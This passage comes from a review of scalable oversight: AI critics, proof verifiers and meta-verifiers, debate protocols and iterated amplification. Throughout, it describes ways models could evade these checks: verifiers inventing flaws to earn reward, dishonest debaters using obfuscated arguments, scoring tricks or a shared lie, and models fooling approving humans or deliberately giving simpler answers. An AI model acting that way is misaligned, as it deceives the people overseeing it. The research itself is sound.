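Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on natural errors. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first labeler had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, people re-examined the answer using its critique, and in 24% of cases they found a flaw that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second labeler gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison favors the critic somewhat, because people re-examined only answers that the critic had flagged.

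CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Teams of a person and the critic wrote reviews about as thorough as the critic's own, with fewer false alarms than the critic but more than people working alone. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance of missed bugs and false alarms would be best for RLHF, because finding out would have required separate data collection and training for each setting, which was too expensive. For the same reason, they did not test whether assisted labels produce a better coding model. They called their critic "only the first step of recursive reward modeling".

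OpenAI has since put automated reviewers into everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents code review as a way to monitor what coding systems produce. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the model reviewed every code change proposed at OpenAI and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The same model, Codex, generates and reviews the code, so the reviewer has the writer's knowledge, as Saunders and colleagues wanted, but probably also many of the writer's blind spots. The reviews help people decide whether to accept code, which is a different use from supplying the training signal for the next coding model.

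### Verifiers and the models that check them

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek did train a model on the judgements of a trained critic. They wanted it to write sound mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Rewarding correct final answers was not enough, because a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning and many proofs have no numerical answer.

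They began with 17,503 competition problems and had mathematicians grade a sample of model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. A second model, the verifier, learned to list the flaws in a proof and predict its grade. Its reward for a predicted grade s′ was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's grade. The verifier could therefore earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade, even if it invented the flaws it listed.

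To close the loophole, mathematicians graded the verifier's written analyses, and the team used those grades to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported flaws are real and justify the grade. The verifier's reward became the product of its accuracy and the meta-verifier's score, so inventing flaws now lowered its reward. The average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of grading accuracy. But the meta-verifier measured that improvement after the verifier had trained on its scores, so the figure is little help in judging whether the verifier had found ways to fool it.

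The verifier then served as the reward model for the model writing the proofs. The proof-writing model also had to grade its own proof, and its total reward was 0.76 times the proof's grade plus 0.24 times a score for honest and accurate self-assessment. A model whose proof is graded 0 still earns 0.24 if it correctly explains why the proof fails, but earns nothing if it calls the proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

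Using heavy computing power, DeepSeek's model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. DeepSeek had mathematicians assess the final proofs, which is a better test than the verifier's own scores, but outside experts did not grade them.

Other papers use similar designs. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies meta-verification to images and finds that the verifier learns better when it marks errors with boxes than when it describes them in words. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses human critiques to train a "MetaCritic" that scores a reward model's critiques. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic by reinforcement learning but keeps the model it criticizes fixed, so it doesn't show how well the critic would work against a model that was learning to evade it.

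Checking proofs remained hard for the leading general-purpose models of mid-2026. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 888 proofs of university-level problems, chosen partly because an automatic verifier had given inconsistent verdicts on them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored best overall, accepting 78% of the valid proofs but rejecting only 56% of the flawed ones for sound reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 was among the best at writing proofs but caught only 35% of the flawed ones. This shows that training a model to produce good work may not make it a good evaluator, though it does not refute Leike's assumption, which concerns how difficult the tasks are.

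Specialized training helped a model verify proofs. Kong and colleagues trained the verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, with rewards from a meta-verifier that could see the experts' analyses. They ran the verifier eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. On held-out proofs, the verifier substantially outperformed GPT-5.5 at telling valid proofs from flawed ones.

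Even a low rate of false alarms can make a critic useless as a source of reward. *RLVP* (2026) compared hand-written rules with a model's own critic as ways to penalize violations. In one set of tests, the critic caught every violation, but training on its verdicts had no effect. A fixed rule that assigned penalties in the same way succeeded in every run. The paper attributes the critic's failure to its false alarm rate of about 6%. An error rate that a human reader could easily tolerate in an assistant may therefore be too high when the assistant's verdict becomes the reward.

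### How much of this is recursive

The original proposal requires a trained assistant to help people judge the next agent, and that agent, or one like it, to help them judge the one after that. Saunders and McAleese and their colleagues built critics but trained no new model on the assisted judgements, so they completed only the first half of one such step. The book-summary experiment went through several levels, but it also divided the task into parts.

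DeepSeek's project comes closest. After the first round, people labeled new and harder proofs with the help of several analyses from the current verifier. Those labels were used to train a better verifier, which supplied the rewards for training a better proof-writer, and the next verifier started from a model that combined both skills. This is effectively recursive reward modeling, though not called that. However, every round stayed within mathematical proof, whereas Leike and colleagues imagined each agent taking on broader tasks than the last.

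Shao and colleagues then noticed that confirming a reported flaw was easier than finding one, and they automated the confirmation too. For each proof, the verifier wrote many analyses, and the meta-verification step decided by vote whether the reported flaws were real. A proof with enough confirmed flaws got the lowest grade any analysis had given it, and one with no confirmed flaws got full marks. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and spot checks showed that they agreed well with expert judgement.

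## Debate: adding an opponent to the evaluation

In recursive reward modeling, people first train a critic and then use it to judge another agent's work. Debate combines these steps by having two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge. Each copy is rewarded for beating the other, so every answer faces a critic about as capable as the model that wrote it. Irving and colleagues hoped this would make honesty the winning strategy, even on questions far beyond the judge's ability.

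### The game and its central claim

Both players see a question and state an answer, and they may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and might be told to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. After training, developers can take a player's opening answer and skip the debate.

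The proposal depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, they hope play will be honest at every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own. They say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one player has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge should not stop the debate as soon as they feel sure, because they may have forgotten about passports when they hear "Bali", and may not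 know about the faster service when they hear Alice's objection.

The debaters don't list every beach, price and temperature. Alice cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beat Alaska. The debate follows one line through a huge tree of possible points and replies, and the result is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters chose their strongest moves. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner cannot explain why a professional's move is good, but can watch two professionals finish the game and count the score.

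### RLHF as one rung of a ladder

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, to make their ranking of tasks precise. They replace the human judge with H, a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They give the players unlimited computing power and assume perfect play.

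| Training method | Answers it can reach | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Those H can work out alone | H(q) | P |
| Reinforcement learning from human preferences | Those H can recognize as right | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two-step game | Those that survive every objection | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ2P |
| Debate of polynomial length | Those that survive a long exchange | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

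Here q is the question, x an answer and y an objection. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP those whose solutions it can check quickly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves is one example.

RLHF is the second row of the table. The same H gives the verdict in every row, and debate only lengthens the exchange that H sees before judging.

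Irving and colleagues argue that the reward model standing in for the judge need not be as capable as the players, because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers could check the reward model by showing it and a person the same debate. Of the four parts of the RLHF loop, debate keeps the human evaluator and the learned model of their judgement. It changes what the evaluator sees to a transcript of an argument, and it trains the policy by self-play, in which a model competes against itself.

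### How a weak judge can check an enormous count

Irving and colleagues show how debate could settle how many primes lie below a very large number. As a small example, suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are actually six. In each round, Alice has to split her count for the current range between its two halves, and Bob picks the half to dispute.

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
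|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. If the total is false, at least one part must be false, so Alice cannot avoid one by splitting the count differently. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether one number is prime.

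The number of steps saved grows quickly with the size of the range. There are about 10^30 numbers up to 2^100, and the best counting method Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10^15 steps, but Bob needs only 100 challenges. However, Bob has to know which half contains the error each time, and to find out he has to count the primes in it. He can do this easily because the proof assumes he has unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

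### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 could not hold a useful debate, so the team tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a neural network to recognize digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels, then used it, without further training, as the judge. The two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing nonzero pixels, one pixel at a time. The players could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them.

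| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, an image counted as a success only if the true digit beat all nine possible lies. Much of the gain comes from making the liar commit in advance, just as Alice may not switch to Hawaii. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The team thinks this happened because players could reveal only inked pixels. An honest player therefore could not refute a false 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 needs ink.

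A search program with full access to the judge picked the pixels in place of trained debaters, and the researchers decided in advance which player would be honest. The experiment therefore shows that the honest side usually had winning moves in this game. It doesn't show whether training would lead a model to choose honesty, or whether a human judge would do as well. Researchers have since tried debates between language models, mostly with another language model as the judge.

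### What the opponent changes

The strongest reason to see debate as more than RLHF with extra help is that it gives the policy no fixed standard to maximize. An argument that wins early in training may lose later, once the opponent has learned the reply. The critic also improves with the model, because the same network can play both sides. A critic that overlooks a flaw can lose the debate as a result, whereas in recursive reward modeling it may never be penalized.

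Debate also changes the safety argument. RLHF relies on the evaluator to recognize good work. Debate requires less of the judge, because it needs only that every false answer has a reply that would persuade the judge, and that the opponent finds that reply. In Irving and colleagues' example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, a judge who has never studied the subject can still confirm that one statement follows from three others, provided both players accept the three.

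The judge's verdicts determine what counts as winning, and therefore where the equilibria are. If people hold a false belief that no short argument can shake, both players do best by defending it. In response, Irving and colleagues suggest majority votes, better instructions and training for judges, but concede that human judges may still fall below the level that debate requires. They also admit that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. Rewarding both players for honesty would not solve this, because nobody can measure honesty directly, and players who no longer compete could profit by telling the same lie.

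Even if the game has a good equilibrium, training may not reach it or stay there. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both players become honest, lose the ability to expose lies through lack of practice, and then one starts lying again and wins.

A debate can reach the wrong answer even when the judge is perfectly rational. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simple model in which the world is a long list of facts and each player gets N statements, each revealing one fact. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, the truth wins because either player can reveal them all, but if it depends on N + 1, the outcome can be as wrong as possible.

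Their examples resemble familiar problems in human arguments. A debater needs ten statements to prove a claim that requires ten conditions, while the opponent can avoid mentioning them. On some questions, every new fact reverses the judge's opinion, so the last speaker wins. A player can also stall by raising a plausible problem that takes several statements to explain away. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order of speakers changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Debates that weigh independent pieces of evidence do better because the order doesn't matter.

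The players in this model cannot make broad claims, such as Alice's count for 9–16. In Alice and Bob's debate, those claims let Bob expose the false total in four challenges without going through all sixteen numbers. Kovařík and Carey themselves think such claims are probably critical to making debate work.

### Lies that neither player can locate

The most serious objection came from a team trying to make debate work. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on tests with human debaters and judges, many of them about physics problems. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the team changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous claim and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the team added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that does not know how the argument continued.

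Another trick exploited the scoring. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whichever figure turns out closer to the outcome, the exaggeration wins 98% of the time. The team therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities.

Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for what they named obfuscated arguments, in which both players know that the conclusion is wrong and that a few of the many steps must be false, but neither knows which. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number made by multiplying two primes. An honest player can show with a standard test that the number is not prime. The dishonest player picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest player would have to start factoring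 the number to say which, and that is far harder than testing whether it is prime. Splitting the claims further does not help, because nearly every small claim the judge checks will be true.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust it. Their physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. The debater chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has many false claims to build on.

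A judge cannot just reject long, fragile arguments, because honest arguments often look like that too. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. An honest expert may also know the answer from experience but have no short explanation an outsider could check.

The objection removes much of debate's theoretical advantage over RLHF. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the players have only polynomial time, people can trust debate only on problems in a class called MA, which are problems with proofs that a fast checker can verify with the help of random numbers. MA is closely related to NP, where Irving and colleagues had placed RLHF, so debate between realistic players can handle roughly the same problems as RLHF. Debate can still save a great deal of human effort on those problems, since the judge may need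 to read only a small part of a long proof.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, show how large that saving could be. They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. In the simplest version of their protocol, the first player writes out the entire argument, the second points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Obfuscation fails because the opponent can check every written step. If the argument has T steps, the honest player's work grows in proportion to T log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

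People do not always give the same answer, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose the first player, a model reviewing research on caffeine and learning, excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters look at that study. The first player wins if the share of raters who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

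This version requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to individual judgements. If a small change in the probabilities of those judgements can change the final probability by up to K times as much, the number of judgements needed grows with K². That number also depends on constants that the proof leaves very large, so even when K is 1, the published protocol calls for millions of samples of the disputed judgement. Constants like these are often chosen to keep a proof simple, so a practical version might need far fewer samples.

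The protocol's main limitation is that it requires everything to be written out. Bob's hundred challenges were impressive because nobody had to list 10^30 numbers, a kind of shortcut this protocol doesn't allow. The protocol also leaves open what happens if the oracle is wrong on some questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this is likely in practice, since developers use reward models that only approximate human judgement.

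### Betting on where the error lies

A later protocol, described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), restores the shortcut by giving the critic an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim on which Bob's estimate seems wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. She gains by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and gains more when the errors are larger. Human judgement decides the last round.

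Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. The part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If Alice hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from Bob, because she can't locate it herself.

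Honest provers pay a price, because Bob can also cast doubt on a true argument that depends on many delicate steps. The protocol therefore needs arguments that are stable. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

where a small ρ means a sturdy argument. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. Overturning it would take errors in a quarter of the favorable studies, which gives ρ = 4. With a 1% chance of error in each study, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, however the errors cluster. An argument that fails if any one of ten steps fails has ρ = 10.

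Getting a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates, where d is the number of rounds. With four rounds, that is 256 debates for the drug example and 10,000 for the ten-step argument. The computation Bob needs also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. That factor is 512 for three claims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice has to split claims into very few parts at a time.

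When no stable argument exists for a claim, the protocol rejects it even if it is true. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but this rule excludes much of mathematics, where one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to proof-checking software and using debate for questions with messier evidence. The definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem of an early version of the paper, and three of the authors later found and fixed it.

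The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so individual verdicts can still be wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol with worst-case guarantees, in which honesty is a dominant strategy (it does best whatever the opponent does). Another limitation of the 2025 proof is that it shows only that a good Bob exists. It constructs Bob through a series of corrections that each require knowing the true answers, so developers could not train Bob that way.

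Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether an opponent is necessary. They object that debate assumes two equally able players, one of them truthful. For tasks with an exact mathematical definition, computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a weak verifier can check any PSPACE problem by questioning a single powerful prover. Unlike the result for debate, this one fails when the task depends on a black box such as human judgement, so the opponent matters most where people still have to do the judging.

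Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the conclusion would still hold if a small fraction of the judgements were wrong. If it would hold with 1% of them wrong, one of their protocols needs on the order of 100 spot checks. They think this tolerance for error is a natural condition, since people make mistakes anyway, and developers could meet it by asking several people the same question. It closely resembles the stability condition in prover-estimator debate. For arguments that meet it, carefully questioning one model may achieve much of what debate was meant to achieve.

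### Whether the players can learn to do this

Most of these proofs concern who would win if both players already understood the judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that debate is a training method, so the players have to learn from the verdicts what convinces the judge. They also doubt that an AI system's main advantage over people will be raw computation, as the complexity results assume. They expect it to be facts about the world that the system has learned and people have not.

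In their model, questions arrive one at a time. A Proposer answers each question and defends the answer, a Responder attacks it, and both see the verdict but never the true answer. The researchers count how often the Proposer is wrong. One example has a single question with two possible answers, and the Proposer can use either of two arguments. One argument settles the verdict, while the other makes it depend on the Responder's reply. A quarter of the time, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. If the Responder then replies poorly, the Proposer wins and keeps repeating the wrong answer forever.

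A sensible Responder would refute it. But the usual worst-case objective does not require this. In the worst case, the Responder faces unbeatable arguments in every round, so all its strategies are equally good. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that a player could have avoided. With that objective, the expected number of wrong answers in the example falls to at most 1.5, however many rounds the players complete.

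Even this is not always enough. In another example, opposed players can be wrong in half of all rounds, while players who cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperative training. But their cooperating players already share the goal of finding the truth, and debate exists because developers cannot assume a model has that goal. The examples are also artificial, and real language models start with extensive knowledge of how people judge things. The examples show a gap in the earlier guarantees, because players may not learn a winning honest strategy even when one exists, but they are not evidence that debate fails in practice.

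The result about mistaken judges bears more directly on RLHF's weakness. Suppose the best learner would make at most d mistakes in total with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which k wrong verdicts force every learner to make mistakes in proportion to k × d, even if the players cooperate. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each question, k wrong labels add little more than k mistakes in the long run. If d is 20, a judge who errs in 1% of debates could therefore raise the model's error rate to many times 1%.

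## Amplification: training on the answers of an assisted human

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of a model. The model then learns to give the person's final answer directly, which makes it more useful for answering harder questions. Of the three proposals from 2018, amplification is the hardest to call a form of RLHF, because the published version uses no reward.

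### The human, the copies and the predictor

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei call the human H and the model X. To answer a question, H asks copies of X a fixed number of subquestions, choosing each new one after reading the answer to the last, and then gives a final answer. X learns from H and these copies together, as it would otherwise learn from H alone.

At first X answers at random, so the team does no better than H. X then learns the simple answers H can give unaided. H can use those to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns these answers too. The team stays a little ahead of X throughout training. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an enormous group of people working together. With two subquestions per question, ten levels of splitting correspond to a group of 2,047 people.

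A person could not do this for every training question, so the method adds H′, a model that predicts what H would do. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some questions with the help of X, and the system records every subquestion and final answer.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict H's decisions.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of X.
4. X learns to reproduce the answers that H′ arrived at.

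H′ has to keep learning because the answers it receives from X change as X improves. Like the reward model in RLHF, it saves human time by standing in for a person, but it produces answers for X to copy rather than scoring answers X has written.

### Splitting a permutation

One of the test tasks shows how the splitting works. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items going to the same place. The question is where item x ends up after k steps, written σᵏ(x). X sees the whole rule, but H can only look up single steps. H therefore cuts the number of steps in half:

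- even number of steps: σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))
- odd number of steps: σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Suppose the rule moves eight items around the loop 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6 → 1, and the question is where item 1 ends up after 13 steps.

| Question | What H asks | Who answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ³(1) | σ(1) = 4, σ(4) = 7, σ(7) = 2 | Three lookups | 2 |
| σ⁶(1) | σ³(1) = 2, σ³(2) = 3 | X, twice | 3 |
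| σ¹³(1) | σ⁶(1) = 3, σ⁶(3) = 8, σ(8) = 5 | X, twice, and one lookup | 5 |

H can answer three-step questions without X. Once X has learned those, H can answer six-step questions, and then 13-step ones. Splitting a 13-step question all the way down would take 13 lookups, the same as following the loop one step at a time. The method becomes efficient only because X learns to answer six-step questions directly. X may do this in a completely different way from H, since it copies only H's final answers.

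Mistakes carry over from one level to the next. If X gets 99% of six-step questions right and its errors are independent, the team gets about 98% of 13-step questions right. In the experiments, the team was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, and X was always less accurate than the team it copied.

### Five tasks and a program in place of the human

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five computing exercises, with a hand-written program as H.

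| Task | Question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Where does an item end up after k steps? | 7,000 |
| Assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network of one-way links? | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | 20,000 |

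X learned all five almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification called on H only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. This saved expert effort, but X still trained on a huge number of answers from H′. Amplification also took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question.

In the shortest-path task, H can improve X's answers without strictly breaking the problem into smaller ones. H asks X for the first step of a route and finds a second candidate, often a random neighboring point. X then helps H decide which is closer to the goal. X can learn from the better choice even when its suggestion was poor.

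These results show that training can be stable even though its target keeps changing and nobody supplies the right answers. They provide no evidence about whether people can split up realistic tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, because the program always had a valid way to divide the question.

### A human signal without a reward

The four parts of the RLHF loop show where amplification departs from it. The last column describes a variant that uses rewards.

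| Part of the loop | RLHF | Amplification by imitation | Amplification by approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose judgement it is | A person's | A person's, with help from copies of the model | A person's, with help from copies of the model |
| What the person sees | Outputs to compare | A question and the answers to its subquestions | The model's answer and help in judging it |
| How that judgement is modeled | A reward model predicts choices | H′ predicts subquestions and answers | A reward model can predict approval |
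| How the policy is trained | Reinforcement learning | Learning to reproduce the team's answer | Reinforcement learning |

The imitation version keeps the reliance on human judgement but replaces both the reward model and reinforcement learning. Its method most resembles that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero searches through possible moves to find better ones than its network would pick alone, then trains the network to imitate the search. But the rules of chess determine who has won, whereas the goal in amplification exists only in how H splits questions and combines answers. Someone comparing two designs for a transit system might ask copies of X about usefulness, cost and risks, then decide how much more to pay for a more reliable service. X has to learn that value judgement from the final answer.

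In RLHF, the policy can score well by finding an answer that the reward model overrates. Imitation instead trains X to match an answer the team has already settled on, so X gains nothing by producing a more impressive one, though it does copy the team's mistakes. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* also points out that a model that planned ahead could give simpler and less useful answers now to make the answers of the people consulting it easier to predict later.

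The overview calls the version that uses rewards "approval-based amplification". X learns to give answers that the assisted human approves of. As in recursive reward modeling, X can find ideas that no human would have had, but it can also gain approval by fooling the human.

With unlimited data and computing power and a perfect learner, imitation would lead to a giant tree of people consulting one another, which Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In the approval version, the tree also contains models, each optimizing for the approval of the part of the tree below it. According to the overview, this makes it much harder to show that the tree is safe. But the approval version can also lead to HCH if the human first decides what they would have answered and then scores the model by how close it came. Training with a reward can therefore amount to imitation, and the risk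 depends on what the reward is given for.

Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use a learned reward, as recursive reward modeling does. The form of amplification they expected to matter most therefore extends RLHF, but the form they tested in 2018 does not.

### How amplification resembles debate

"AI safety via debate" argues that debate and amplification are roughly equivalent. It divides amplification into three roles: one model answers the question, another asks subquestions, and a third checks the result. These correspond to one debater, the opposing debater and the judge. In theory, both methods can solve the same large class of problems, PSPACE.

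Amplification differs from debate mainly in how the questioner learns. In amplification, the questioner learns to copy the subquestions people ask, while in debate the opponent learns to ask whatever will expose a bad answer. The two methods would become more alike if developers trained amplification's questioner to expose inconsistencies, or trained debaters partly on statements written by people.

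Debate has an advantage over amplification when there are too many possible subquestions. Suppose a person wants the best of 1,000 vacation destinations and can compare only two at a time. In a debate, Alice names one and Bob has to name a better one, so two moves may be enough. Amplification would need about ten levels of splitting, like the rounds of a knockout tournament with 1,000 players.

A different advantage of amplification is that a separate copy of X answers each subquestion, without having to defend an answer to the original question. Christiano and colleagues describe this as the largest conceptual difference between the methods. A debater answers subquestions while defending a position, so the judge has to allow for answers slanted to support it. A debater also gets one verdict on the whole exchange during training, while X gets a target answer for each question.

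### Book summaries as amplification with rewards

The main trial of amplification with real human feedback is OpenAI's book-summary project. Wu and colleagues call it a specific form of amplification, but it simplifies the original method. A fixed program split each book into passages, so the model never learned to split a task. Training also started with the short passages and moved up the tree of tasks only when those summaries looked good, whereas Christiano and colleagues trained on questions from the whole tree.

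The model first learned to imitate human-written summaries and then went through the RLHF loop. The same labelers wrote and compared summaries, which allowed a fairly direct test of imitation against training on rewards.

Wu and colleagues ran this test on short passages with a 6-billion-parameter model. Training on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 written summaries. With twice as much data, the mixture was clearly better. Comparisons also took a third as long to collect as written summaries. Once the model was reasonably good, training with rewards made better use of people's time than imitation did. This supports the expectation that practical amplification would need a reward function.

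The trial's results were less encouraging for repeated splitting. The team tested its models on the 40 most popular books of 2020, and two people read each book and rated the summaries. More than 15% of the best model's summaries scored five out of seven, but its average score was well below the average for human-written summaries. Training on only the first section of each book (10 to 13 passages and one summary combining them) worked about as well as training at every level. The last model trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before it.

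The team also did not train a model to answer without the tree. Summarizing a whole book in one pass would have required a model that could read far more than the 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, that theirs could take in at once. The project therefore shows that people can supervise a long task through summaries of its parts, but the team did not carry out the cycle in which each better model helps train the next.

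Wu and colleagues warn that splitting the task "could be fundamentally limiting". In a mystery, a detail may seem trivial until the final chapters. Small signs of love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary yet together form one of the book's main themes, which someone who reads only the summaries would miss.

### Problems that may not come apart

Amplification relies on the assumption, called factored cognition, that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into parts that others can handle without knowing the whole. Critics object that this conflicts with experience in companies. Ten engineers can design a better machine than one, but they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until they all understand most of the project. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be in the software, and an engineer who has seen only the laser question will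 not find it. On this view, replacing the ten engineers with a hundred people who each work a tenth as long would ruin the project.

Christiano and colleagues reply that amplification can work with much less efficient teamwork than a company needs, because the team only has to do better than a single copy of X. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, X still has something to learn. The copies can work one after another, and they have no careers or departments to protect. Defenders add that developers only have to work out once how the copies should cooperate, since every copy is the same model, whereas a company has to train each new employee.

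These replies are good reasons not to treat companies as a direct test, but they are weaker against the laser example, where the problem is missing information rather than bad incentives or high costs. Critics also doubt that good intentions are enough in a very large tree. If each person passes on the most convincing answer they receive, a persuasive mistake can spread from the bottom to the top even though everyone is trying to help.

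*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a late 2018 experiment that tested a simple form of factored cognition on people. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical coding problems that would take one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each person had ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone new. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. The longest chain had 41 people and failed at least partly because none of them found a mistake in one line of code.

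The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so a lone programmer given the same time would probably have solved many more. But Goldhaber and Evans made no controlled comparison, the work was unevenly spread, and most players had little practice. The relay also differs from amplification, in which each helper gets a separate question instead of taking over a half-finished project. One participant recalled receiving ten-page documents and, in a few cases, spending the whole ten minutes reading the problem and the earlier attempts. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This suggests that splitting can work once someone has found a good way to divide the problem, and that finding one in ten minutes is the hard part.

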